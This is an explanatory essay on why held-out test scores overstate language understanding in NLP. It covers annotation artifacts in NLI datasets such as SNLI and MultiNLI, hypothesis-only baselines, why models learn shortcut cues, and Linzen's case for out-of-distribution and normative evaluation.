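# Why held-out test sets overstate language understanding, and the case for out-of-distribution tests

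## How language understanding is tested and what a held-out score guarantees

A held-out test set is a collection of items with known answers that researchers keep out of a machine learning model's training and use only to score the trained model. Much of the evidence that computer systems understand language comes from scores on such sets. Usually a team collects one large dataset and divides it at random into training and test items. Because both sets of items come from the same process, this is called an in-distribution test. Critics argue that it rewards a model for picking up surface cues found in both parts of the dataset, so a model can score well and still make errors no competent speaker would make. They want out-of-distribution tests, whose items come from a different process, usually one designed so that those cues no longer predict the answer. Some researchers share this concern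 but would rather edit existing test items by hand or repair in-distribution benchmarks. Others cite evidence that held-out scores still rank models correctly, even if they overstate how well the models understand language.

In this debate, "understanding" means answering as a competent speaker would across the full range of inputs a task covers. The debate does not depend on whether models have inner experience.

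### From raw text to a test score

*How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (Linzen, 2020) criticizes the three-stage procedure that researchers used to train and test the models that started the dispute. In the first stage, pretraining, a neural network learns to fill in missing words in a very large body of text, without human labels. BERT, the 2018 Google model behind much of the early evidence, trained on 3.3 billion words, and T5, released a year later, trained on roughly 130 billion by Linzen's estimate. In the second stage, fine-tuning, the network trains further on labeled examples of one task, which may number from several hundred to several hundred thousand. Finally, researchers score the model on the held-out portion of that same labeled dataset.

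The debate centers on natural language inference (NLI). In this task, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (the "neutral" label). In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave their workers the example premise "Two dogs are running through a field." This premise entails "There are animals outdoors," contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch," and leaves open "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."

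NLI appeals to researchers because it tests little besides a grasp of sentence meaning. A system doesn't have to write or search for anything, but it must handle quantifiers, tense, negation and pronouns. The correct label can be unclear, though. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences describe the same sinking. Bowman and colleagues dealt with this by tying both sentences in each pair to a single photographed scene.

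### Who wrote the items

That 2015 dataset is the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), whose premises are photo captions. About 2,500 crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online, read captions without seeing the photos. For each caption, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. This produced 570,152 pairs, of which 10,000 form the test set. Four more workers labeled each test pair, and the majority label among those four and the original writer's became the official answer. An individual worker's label matched the official one 89% of the time.

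MultiNLI, introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017), applied the same method to a wider range of English. Its premises came from ten genres, including fiction, telephone calls, travel guides and government documents, and 387 crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. The corpus holds 433,000 pairs, an average of over a thousand per worker. Both teams made sure that no premise appeared in both the training and test sets, but neither did the same for workers.

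Five of the ten MultiNLI genres appear only in the development and test sets, so models can be tested on genres they weren't trained on. The strongest model Williams and colleagues tried scored 72.3% on the familiar genres and 72.1% on the unfamiliar ones. The model may have generalized well to new genres, but a new genre changes only the premises. The hypotheses still came from the same pool of workers following nearly the same instructions, so any habits those workers had when inventing contradictions would appear in both the training and test data. *Lost in Inference* (2024) still used MultiNLI to evaluate large language models.

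SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, tests reading comprehension. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed crowdworkers paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and asked them to write up to five questions about each paragraph and highlight the answers in the text. The workers therefore wrote each question while looking at its answer, though the team disabled copy and paste and urged them to use their own words. The team randomly assigned 80% of the articles to training and 10% each to development and testing. The usual score is F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and a human one.

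Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) combined nine existing datasets into one benchmark, *GLUE*. The datasets include MultiNLI, a converted version of SQuAD, movie-review sentiment, question pairs from Quora and grammaticality judgments from linguistics publications. The task scores are averaged into a single number for a public leaderboard. The benchmark also has 1,100 handwritten diagnostic NLI examples, which do not count toward that number. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) built a harder successor, *SuperGLUE*. They kept GLUE's two hardest tasks, received about 30 proposals through an open call, and rejected any task that was too easy for BERT or too hard for untrained people. The final eight tasks use items from sources including anonymous Google queries, news articles and novels.

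*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces how a high score on the two General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE) benchmarks, each a list of tasks, came to count as a general marker of progress in the field.

### The guarantee

A held-out score does come with a mathematical guarantee, and its conditions matter more to this debate than its size. Suppose a model has some true accuracy $a$ on the whole population of items that a process could produce. Researchers cannot observe $a$. They draw $n$ items independently from that population, mark each answer right or wrong, and compute the measured accuracy $\hat{a}$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how often the two can lie far apart:

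$$P\left(|\hat{a} - a| \ge t\right) \le 2\exp(-2nt^2)$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for $t$ gives the 95% margin, $t = \sqrt{\ln(40)/2n}$. With 10,000 test items, the size of SNLI's test set, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points. It shrinks with the square root of $n$, so halving it takes four times as many test items. SuperGLUE's pronoun task has only 146 test items, so its margin is about 11 points.

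The bound holds for any model, from a lookup table to a neural network of any size, provided the model is fixed without any knowledge of the test items. Leaderboards make that condition hard to meet. As *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes, a researcher sees one model's test score, gets an idea, and builds the next model partly in response. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives the rates at which the guarantee weakens. For $k$ models chosen in advance and tested on $n$ items, the error grows only like $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. With 10,000 items, the 95% margin rises from 1.4 points for one model to about 2 for a hundred. If each model can depend on earlier scores, a simple strategy can bias the result by as much as $\sqrt{k/n}$, which is ten points for the same hundred models and 10,000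 items. Mania and colleagues offer reasons why the bias in practice is well below this worst case, but SuperGLUE's organizers still capped submissions at six a month.

The independence assumption is also doubtful. SQuAD's 9,533 test questions come from just 46 articles. Questions about the same article share a subject and often an author, so they carry less information than 9,533 independent questions would, and the real margin of error is wider than the formula gives.

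The guarantee applies only to that population, and this limit is central to the debate. For SNLI, the population consists of the sentence pairs that crowdworkers would write if they kept receiving photo captions and the same instructions. Pairs written by a linguist, a lawyer or a different group of workers would come from another distribution, so the guarantee doesn't cover them, however large $n$ is.

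Wang and colleagues note in the GLUE paper that NLI has no natural input distribution to sample from, since people don't label pairs of sentences in everyday life. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, distinguish a task from a benchmark. A task is a skill, such as recognizing what follows from a sentence. A benchmark is one dataset and one metric that stand in for that skill. Hoeffding's inequality lets us use a model's score on a test sample to estimate its score on the benchmark's population. Inferring how well the model performs the task requires a different kind of argument, and Bowman and Dahl doubt that anyone can prove in general that this inference holds.

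### Why a second test can give a different score

Suppose a model does well on an old test set and worse on a new one. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, split the difference into three parts. Write $S$ for the old test set and $D$ for the distribution behind it, $S'$ and $D'$ for the new ones, and $L$ for the model's average loss, where lower is better. Then

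$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap. It measures how far the old score flatters the model because its builders had learned from earlier results on $S$. The second is the distribution gap, the change in true performance when the items come from $D'$ instead of $D$. The last is the sampling gap, the luck of which items happened to land in $S'$. (Miller and colleagues call it the generalization gap, an unhelpful name in a debate where everyone uses "generalization" for the second bracket.)

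In an invented example, a model scores 90% accuracy on the old test, but its true accuracy on that distribution is 89.5%. Its true accuracy on the new distribution is 75%, and it scores 74.6% on the new test set. Of the 15.4 points lost, 0.5 come from adaptivity, 14.5 from the change in distribution and 0.4 from sampling.

The argument over held-out tests concerns the distribution gap. Sampling error is small when the test is large. Miller and colleagues estimated it at about 0.6 F1 points either way on a new Wikipedia test set of about 8,000 questions. They also found no evidence of adaptivity on SQuAD, though it was reasonable to suspect it. The critics' point is that a model can score a legitimate 90% on a held-out test and still fail on items from elsewhere.

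The distribution gap depends on $D'$, which the new test's builder chooses. Bowman and Dahl point out that any imperfect model would fail a benchmark made up entirely of its own errors. A large gap therefore means little until someone has argued that the new items are a fair test of the task.

### The puzzle of 2019 and 2020

All this might have stayed a technical worry had scores not risen so fast.

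| Date | System | Benchmark | Score | Human estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Best system at launch | GLUE | 70.0 | 87.1 |
| May 2019 | A variant of BERT | GLUE | 83.9 | 87.1 |
| July 2019 | XLNet | GLUE | 88.4 | 87.1 |
| 2019 | BERT with extra training data, at launch | SuperGLUE | 71.5 | 89.8 |
| October 2019 | T5 | SuperGLUE | 88.9 | 89.8 |

Nangia and Bowman published an estimate of human performance on GLUE in May 2019 (*Human vs. Muppet*), and a model passed it about six weeks later, by early July. SuperGLUE was meant to last longer, but within months T5 came within a point of its human score. By 2021, Bowman and Dahl considered all eight SuperGLUE tasks effectively saturated.

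The human scores deserve some suspicion. Nangia and Bowman's crowdworkers were given brief instructions and 20 practice examples per task, then labeled up to 500 test items, with the majority of five votes as the human answer. On the Quora task, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, BERT beat them by more than 12 F1 points. But BERT had been trained on 364,000 labeled examples, and Nangia and Bowman could not work out instructions that matched the labels. When they cut BERT's training data to 1,000 examples, it fell below the humans. Much of its lead seems to have come from familiarity with how that dataset was labeled. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) reports that SuperGLUE's creators used even fewer items for their own human estimates, only 100 per task.

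Unreliable baselines explain why "superhuman" was the wrong word, but not why the same generation of models did poorly on other items. On GLUE's hand-written diagnostic examples, the best systems of mid-2019 scored 0.42 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.80. In one example, the model must decide whether "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" entails "I have never seen a hummingbird", which it does not. The people were researchers in the field, a harder standard to match than crowdworkers, but the models also scored at or below chance on some kinds of sentence.

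Results on GLUE's Winograd task, which asks what a pronoun refers to, were another hint. The items were designed to defeat simple statistical methods, and in May 2019 no system on the leaderboard could beat always giving the most common answer, while the crowdworkers got 95.9%. This evidence is less clear, because the task had only 634 training examples, and by July a method of generating more had raised the best score to 90.4%.

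The clearest failure involved word order. BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, scored about 86% on MultiNLI's test set, some six points below the human estimate. Yet Linzen reports that the fine-tuned model would probably classify "the suspect followed the detective" as entailed by "the detective followed the suspect."

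## How cues shared by training and test data raise a score

A model can confuse who followed whom in a sentence and still score well on MultiNLI if a surface feature predicts the label. Such a feature is a shared cue if it predicts the label in both the training and the test data without being a valid reason for it. Randomly splitting a dataset leaves a cue about equally predictive in both parts.

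### A worked example

Suppose a task has two labels, "yes" and "no", each correct for half the items. The answer is usually "no" when the word "not" appears and "yes" when it doesn't, and this rule gives the right label for 90% of items. A model that only looks for "not" scores 90%. Another model that ignores this cue and does the task as intended, but gets 12% of the items wrong, scores 88% and ranks lower.

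Most real models probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose a model follows the cue on a random fraction $w$ of items and works out the rest with accuracy $a$. If the cue agrees with the label in a fraction $q$ of the test items, the model's accuracy is

$$A(q) = wq + (1-w)a$$

With $a = 0.88$, three such models would score as follows.

| Weight on the cue | Held-out test ($q = 0.9$) | Cue uninformative ($q = 0.5$) | Cue always wrong ($q = 0$) |
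|---|---|---|---|
| $w = 0$ | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| $w = 0.5$ | 89% | 69% | 44% |
| $w = 1$ | 90% | 50% | 0% |

The held-out scores span two percentage points, and on a test of 1,000 items chance could easily reverse the order of neighboring rows. The same models are 38 points apart when the cue is uninformative and 88 points apart when it is always wrong. Accuracy is linear in $q$ with slope $w$, so we can calculate $w$ from two tests with different agreement rates. For example, accuracies of 89% at $q = 0.9$ and 69% at $q = 0.5$ give $w = (0.89 - 0.69)/(0.9 - 0.5) = 0.5$. A held-out test has only one value of $q$, and collecting more data from the same process doesn't add another.

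In this formula the cue changes the score by $w(q - a)$, which is small here because the cue and the skill are about equally reliable. A model that uses the cue selectively can gain much more. Suppose it solves 76% of items and guesses on the other 24%, which again gives 88%. If it follows the cue instead of guessing, its held-out score rises to $0.76 + 0.24 \times 0.9 = 97.6\%$, though it is no better at the task. Its score falls back to 88% when the cue is uninformative and to 76% when the cue is always wrong. It still does the task properly on about three quarters of the items, so "the model relies on a shortcut" would be a misleading summary.

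### What crowdworkers left in their sentences

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, suspected that SNLI's workers, hurrying through one caption after another, had fallen into routines, and looked for traces of them in the hypotheses. For each word and label they computed the pointwise mutual information,

$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{label})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{label})}$$

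which is zero when the word is no more common under that label than overall, and positive when the word favors the label.

Workers followed recognizable routines. To write a sentence that was definitely true, they made the caption vaguer, changing a dog to an "animal", a guitar to an "instrument", a beach to "outdoors", and exact numbers to "some" or "at least". For a sentence that might be true, they added a detail the caption left open, such as "tall", "sad" or "favorite", or gave a reason or purpose. For a false sentence, they used "nobody", "no" or "never", or said the person was "sleeping", which contradicts almost anything someone in a photo might be doing. Even "cat" signals a contradiction, probably because so many photos showed dogs. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every SNLI hypothesis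 containing "nobody is" carries the contradiction label.

The length of a hypothesis is also a cue to its label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Workers seem to have written many entailments by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

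The instructions may be partly responsible. Their example about two dogs in a field used the same tricks, with "animals outdoors" in the entailment and "to catch a stick" in the neutral sentence. Gururangan and colleagues think the example primed people to use these tricks too.

No single word gives away many items, so the team measured the combined effect with a hypothesis-only classifier. They trained fastText, a simple program that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences, to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Nobody can say whether "a woman is asleep" follows from a sentence they haven't read, yet fastText got 67.0% right on SNLI, where always giving the most common label gets 34.3%. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% for the genres in the training data, against 35.4% for the most common label.

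It also scored 52.3% on MultiNLI's unfamiliar genres, so the workers' habits did carry over from one genre to another almost intact.

### Cues outside SNLI

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of check on ten NLI datasets, using a neural network instead of fastText. On six, the network clearly beat a baseline that always guesses the most common label. It scored 69.0% on SNLI, about double the 34.3% baseline, and beat the baseline by about 20 points on MultiNLI. In both datasets, people wrote the hypotheses specifically for the dataset. Gains were generally smaller on the five datasets where people had only labeled existing pairs, and on three of those the network did no better than the baseline.

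A dataset can contain such cues even without human writers. In FN+, a program replaced words with supposed paraphrases, producing sentences like "That is the road the system works." Bad replacements tended to make a hypothesis both false and ungrammatical, so grammar became a cue. Poliak and colleagues read 200 of the hypotheses. Of those the network had correctly labeled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it had correctly labeled as not entailed.

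A network can also succeed without the premise by using ordinary knowledge of the world. On a dataset called SPR, a network that saw only the hypothesis scored 86.6%, against 65.4% for always guessing the most common label. This was the largest gain outside SNLI, and the score was higher than that of any published system that used both sentences. Many SPR hypotheses have the form "X was sentient." The network correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient." A competent speaker would use the same knowledge about experts and campaigns. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different kind of bias, "not strictly wrong" but still a way to answer without reading the premise. Whether such a correlation should be called spurious is a separate dispute.

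### From an available cue to a used one

A hypothesis-only score describes the dataset, so Gururangan and colleagues also tested whether ordinary NLI models depended on the same cues. They split each test set into "easy" items, which fastText had labeled correctly without the premise, and "hard" items, which were the rest. They then retrained three leading models on the full training sets, with premises, and scored them on each part.

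| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |

"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" concludes that such models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts". DIIN does score 20.7 points lower on hard items than on easy ones, but this gap doesn't fully support the conclusion. If we take fastText's guess as the cue, it is right on every easy item ($q = 1$) and wrong on every hard one ($q = 0$). If the two sets were otherwise equally difficult, the gap would equal $w$, the share of items on which DIIN follows the cue, and its skill $a$, meaning its accuracy on the rest, would be about 92%. But a model with that much skill would do better on SNLI by ignoring a cue that is right only 67% of the time, and training should have pushed it to do so. So either DIIN used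 the cue selectively, for example by following it only where it would otherwise have guessed, or hard items are harder for other reasons.

There are probably other reasons. The items fastText gets wrong are unusual, and some have doubtful official labels. If a worker wrote a sentence intended to be false but the other labelers voted for neutral, the wording will suggest contradiction and the item will be classed as hard. Human scores on the easy and hard items would help settle this, but the team didn't collect any.

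Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, ran a more direct test by changing the training data. They collected short word patterns strongly tied to one label, such as "video games", which goes with the contradiction label 85% of the time. They called a test item easy if every such pattern in its hypothesis pointed to the right label, and hard if every one pointed to a wrong label. They removed training items containing patterns tied to one label more than 70% of the time, which left 44% of SNLI's training set. For comparison, they also trained on a random selection of the same size and label mix.

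InferSent scored 56.0% on hard items after random removal and 61.5% after targeted removal. Its score on easy items fell from 96.9% to 86.4%, and its overall score fell from 82.8% to 80.9%. Two other models' scores changed in the same directions. Both kinds of removal left the same amount of data, so at least part of the easy-hard gap must come from what the models learned from items with cues. The lower overall score also shows that a model less dependent on cues did worse on the held-out test. A gap of 24.9 points remained between easy and hard items, and the experiment can't show how much of it came from weaker cues and how much from real difficulty.

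Pretraining narrowed the gap between easy and hard items but did not close it. With the full training set, InferSent, which predates BERT-style pretraining, scored 97.2% on easy items and 58.9% on hard ones. RoBERTa, a more thoroughly pretrained relative of BERT, scored 98.9% and 75.8%.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, objected to this inference. They argue that a model trained without the premise has to learn the cues, but the same model trained on both sentences might still learn the intended task. To check, they kept the hypothesis fixed and rewrote the premise by hand so that the correct label changed. In one SNLI pair, the premise described a girl walking an ox through a green field, and the hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." They rewrote the premise so that the girl was riding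 the ox in the Sahara, which changed the label from contradiction to entailment. They made 300 such edits, all to SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labeled correctly.

Any cue in the hypothesis now pointed to the old label, so a model that used nothing else would score about zero. RoBERTa averaged 73%, while a word-counting model that received both sentences scored 16%, which shows that RoBERTa was using the premise. But its average was below the 91% it scored on ordinary SNLI items, and its results varied with the type of edit. It correctly labeled 90% of the pairs changed from contradiction to entailment but only 42% of those changed from neutral to entailment. These results are hard to reconcile with the confident second half of the paper's title. The text makes the more careful claim that models overcome the cues in "many, but not all, cases".

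How far a model leans on the cue also depends on the dataset. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the premise swap. They took pairs that a model had labeled as entailment or contradiction, replaced each premise with one drawn at random from the same dataset, and counted how often the model changed its label. The correct label for two unrelated sentences is neutral, so it should nearly always change. (They left SNLI out, because its captions are so alike that this held for only 70% of the random pairs they checked.)

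When the premise was replaced with an unrelated sentence, models fine-tuned on MultiNLI changed their answer between 47% and 82% of the time. Otherwise, they still claimed that the hypothesis followed from the premise or contradicted it. On SQuAD 2.0, a version of the reading test that includes unanswerable questions, models changed their answer at least 97% of the time, even though a model trained on only part of the input also scored very well. A high partial-input score therefore did not reliably predict how the full model behaved. When the cues were weak, so that the partial-input model beat guessing the most common label by less than ten points, full models were mostly robust.

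Elazar and colleagues also got a result close to the worked example with a real model. T5-large, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, scored 89.3% on held-out items and changed its answer after 71.5% of swaps. They then added mismatched pairs, labeled neutral, to the training data and retrained the model. It again scored 89.3% on held-out items, but now changed its answer after 99.7% of swaps. Held-out scores therefore gave no basis for choosing between the two models. The 99.7% figure makes the second model look slightly better than it is, since its extra training items had the same form as the test. It might also have learned only that sentences with no words in common are neutral. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model relying on word overlap could pass their test and still fail HANS, a challenge set designed to expose that reliance.

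Researchers have since distinguished the cues a model could use from those it does use in other kinds of evaluation, too. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies this distinction to AI judges that read the log of an agent's failed run and try to locate the error. Its method moves one cue in the log without moving the error, so any change in the judge's verdict must come from the cue.

A low hypothesis-only score can also mislead. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, planted a code in SNLI by adding one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis. Each label had three combinations of code words, arranged so that neither word alone identified the label. A model given both sentences could use the code to label every example correctly without understanding either sentence, but a classifier given only one sentence could not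 detect the code.

The check also depends on which model is used, because a model has to train on a dataset's own hypotheses to learn which words mark which label there. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian culture, reports that two instruction-tuned models had F1 scores between 21 and 29 without the premise, below the 33.3% expected from chance, and cites this as evidence that the data is robust against simple artifacts. But a general model that answers "neutral" whenever the premise is missing would also get a low score, whatever cues the hypotheses contained.

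### Why training settles on the cue

Even when the premise and hypothesis together determine the label, a model can rely on a cue that is sometimes wrong because the valid features are too noisy or too hard to extract, and the cue supplies information the model otherwise lacks. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, investigated whether models also rely on such cues without these difficulties. In the tasks they studied, a valid feature predicts the label perfectly, a simple linear rule can use it, and the cue is a single two-valued number that agrees with the label only some of the time. Learners still used the cue, and Nagarajan and colleagues traced this to two separate mechanisms.

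One reason a classifier relies on a cue even when valid features would be enough is geometric. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The max-margin classifier, which gradient descent approaches if it runs long enough on separable data, has the smallest overall weights that still put every training item at least a distance of 1 on the correct side. In image data, Nagarajan and colleagues found that fitting more items takes larger weights, presumably because a bigger sample contains more awkward cases. The training items can be divided into a majority, where the cue agrees with the label, and a minority, where it doesn't. Fitting all of them with valid features alone takes large weights. The overall weights can be smaller if the classifier puts some weight on the cue, which fits most of the majority, and uses the valid features for the few items left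 over.

Let $r$ be the size of the valid-feature weights needed to fit the minority alone, divided by the size needed to fit all items. If the cue takes the values $+1$ and $-1$, its weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ in the max-margin classifier satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

A rarer minority makes $r$ smaller. At $r = 0.04$, the cue's weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the cue then shifts an item's score by at least 1.2, which is enough to put an item that was at a distance of 1 on the wrong side. As the cue becomes uninformative, $r$ approaches 1 and the upper bound forces the weight toward zero.

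The other mechanism is statistical, and it works even when the max-margin classifier would give the cue no weight. At the start of training all items have about the same loss, so the first update moves each weight in proportion to how well its feature matches the label on average. For a cue that is right with probability $p$, that average is $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$, or 0.8 when $p = 0.9$. A perfect feature of the same scale gets 1, so after the first update the cue has four fifths as much weight as the perfect feature. Later updates could undo this, but they shrink as the model fits the data. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the cue's influence relative to the valid features fades only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time, so going from a thousand units of training to a million would only halve it.

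To isolate the effect of how often a cue agrees with the label, researchers trained neural networks on an image dataset that contained every picture twice, once with the cue agreeing with the label and once with it disagreeing. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication doesn't change the geometry of the data, so any added dependence on the cue had to come from the frequencies. Networks trained on the unbalanced dataset made more mistakes when the cue changed.

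The proofs cover linear classifiers, and most of the experiments use small images of digits and objects, so applying the results to NLI requires some extrapolation. But SNLI meets the same conditions, since "nobody" nearly always marks a contradiction and the exceptions are rare enough for a model to handle one by one.

A related explanation is that learning may favor short rules. Many rules can fit the same training data, and the shortest may be a shortcut. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that must recognize strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. If it trains only on strings of up to four characters, the rule "accept 01 and 0011" fits perfectly and may be shorter than a rule that counts, but it fails on every longer string of this form.

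Yang and colleagues planted cues in an arithmetic task. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to evaluate nested expressions step by step, and arranged the training data so that some other feature of the written steps matched the final answer. On held-out items with the cue intact, the models scored at least 99.7% in all six versions of the experiment. When the cue no longer matched the answer, accuracy fell to between 0.3% and 14.7%, and between 70% and 99% of answers followed the cue. The task itself wasn't too hard, since the same network still got between 86% and 99.7% of answers right when it was set up to work on each subproblem without access to the surrounding text. The models were small and the cues artificial, but the near-perfect held-out scores did not reveal that the models relied on the cues.

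### When language models write the items

Hurried crowdworkers left these cues, so Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, tested whether language models would leave them too. GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B received the same instructions as SNLI's workers and wrote new hypotheses for a third of the training captions. The new hypotheses were mostly sound. In a sample of 300, the researchers agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than with SNLI's own.

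The cues were stronger in hypotheses written by language models than in those written by people. A BERT classifier given only the hypothesis scored 72% on the human-written hypotheses, 86% on Mistral's, 91% on Llama's and 96% on GPT-4's. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of those it wrote. Mistral often used "sitting on a bench". Some words that predicted the label, including "couch", came from the example in the instructions. Gururangan and colleagues had suspected something similar with the human workers.

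The language models' writing patterns also resembled the human ones. A classifier trained only on human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses and 72% on new human ones. GPT-4 seems to have followed the crowdworkers' patterns more consistently than the crowdworkers did. All three models date from 2023, and each wrote with one fixed prompt and no filtering, so newer models with better instructions might vary their sentences more. Human involvement may also help. On WANLI, a dataset that combines machine-written items with human revision and labeling, Elazar and colleagues found that hypothesis-only models beat guessing the most common label by just 7.4 points.

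A follow-up, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), reports the same range of 86% to 96% and cites Srikanth and Rudinger's caution that it is unclear how much these cues harm models trained on them. The danger for testing is clearer, because if GPT-4 wrote both the training and test sets of a benchmark, a model could score 96% on the test set without reading the premises.

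## The case for testing outside the training distribution

To find out how much a model depends on shared cues, researchers can test it on items where those cues don't predict the right answers. Linzen, a cognitive scientist who studies how people and neural networks learn grammar, argued for such tests in 2020. The argument concerns both how much text a model is trained on and where the test items come from.

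### Linzen's case against PAID

Linzen calls the standard procedure Pretraining-Agnostic Identically Distributed (PAID) evaluation. "Pretraining-agnostic" means that a leaderboard doesn't account for how much text each model was pretrained on. "Identically distributed" means that the test examples are drawn from the same distribution as the training data.

The argument assumes that the goal is to build a system that learns language as efficiently as a person and extends it to new sentences and tasks as a person would. Not everyone in the field shares that goal, and Linzen grants that the models PAID favors are valuable in applications. He recommends "supplementing or replacing" PAID in the paper's abstract, but in the conclusion he calls only for a parallel system of evaluation.

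People learn language from relatively little exposure. Recordings from one MIT professor's home showed that the professor's child heard or produced about eight million words between the ages of 9 and 24 months. Children in poorer Western families get about three million words a year. The Tsimane of Bolivia spend about one-fifteenth as much time per hour talking to their children as highly educated American families do. Linzen estimates that a person encounters under 100 million words before adulthood, though the professor's child would pass that mark at about 16. T5 was trained on roughly 1,300 times that number of words.

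A leaderboard that doesn't control for training data compares combinations of architecture, corpus size and computing budget. That helps an engineer choose a finished model for a product, but it doesn't show which architecture learns most from a given amount of text. Linzen attributes T5's large lead over BERT on SuperGLUE mainly to scale, since both are transformers with similar training objectives. A model that learned efficiently from a few dozen million words would rank far below T5 and get little further attention.

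PAID also favors what Linzen calls low-bias models. Any finite set of examples fits many rules, so every learner needs an inductive bias, a preference for some generalizations over others. A low-bias model has weak preferences, so what it learns depends mostly on the data. Such models tend to have simple architectures that scale easily. They also absorb the fine-grained statistics of a dataset, whether or not those statistics hold anywhere else. Networks with explicit symbolic structure are harder to scale but do well on smaller datasets, and a PAID leaderboard gives researchers little reason to work on them. In 2020, Linzen raised the possibility, then a conjecture, that large transformers work well only with far more text than a person ever gets, in which case the field could be exploring in the wrong direction.

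A random split draws the test set from the same process as the training set. If a model learns a different rule from the one the dataset's designers intended, but the two agree on nearly every item that process produces, the test can't distinguish them. For example, a model that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction will be wrong about "the man is awake" and "the man is not sleeping", because the first sentence entails the second. But such pairs are as rare in the test set as in the training set.

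*What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (Linzen, 2019) gives figures that show how rare informative test cases can be. To choose correctly between "is" and "are" after "the key to the cabinets", a language model has to match the verb to "key" and ignore "cabinets", which linguists call an attractor. In Wikipedia, 95% of verbs have no attractor between them and their subject, and only 0.25% have three or more. A model could get every verb in that last group wrong and lose only a quarter of a percentage point of accuracy on a random sample. In one comparison Linzen describes, a network that predicted the average word better than another made three times as many errors on sentences with four attractors.

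Linzen also considers the comparison with human annotators arguably unfair, because a model has seen hundreds of thousands of examples from the process that produced the test items, while the annotators have to rely on their general understanding of the language. Linzen suggests an "entertaining though somewhat cruel" experiment in which people would get as much exposure to a dataset's quirks as the models do. Nangia and Bowman addressed the same question by reducing BERT's training data instead.

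The argument for testing outside the training distribution is separable from the argument for limiting how much text models are trained on. Someone who doesn't care how many words a model has read can still want tests that distinguish the intended rule from a shortcut. A model trained on only as much text as a child encounters could still learn the shortcut that "not" means contradiction.

### What Linzen would test instead

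Linzen proposes a "Generalization Leaderboard" instead. All models would pretrain on the same corpus, with separate rankings for smaller and smaller portions of it, some below 100 million words. One ranking could use CHILDES, a collection of transcripts of speech to children. Several languages would have matching corpora and tests, and a model would learn each language separately, since people don't need to learn English first. Some researchers object that children also see and touch the world, so comparing word counts is meaningless. Linzen doubts that any plausible amount of such experience could make up the difference between 50 million words and 130 billion, but proposes measuring its effect with datasets that combine text and images.

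Linzen wants "normative evaluation", in which experts write controlled test items that show how a competent speaker should perform the task. The experts would design the items so that heuristics that ignore linguistic principles fail. Experts cost more than crowdworkers, but Linzen expects them to produce considerably better items.

Linzen proposes not fine-tuning models on the benchmark itself, because researchers may never manage to build a dataset without unintended regularities, and fine-tuning could teach a model those regularities. A model still has to learn the task, but it can do so from a different dataset, preferably from only a few examples (few-shot learning). The existing GLUE tasks could be used for this training.

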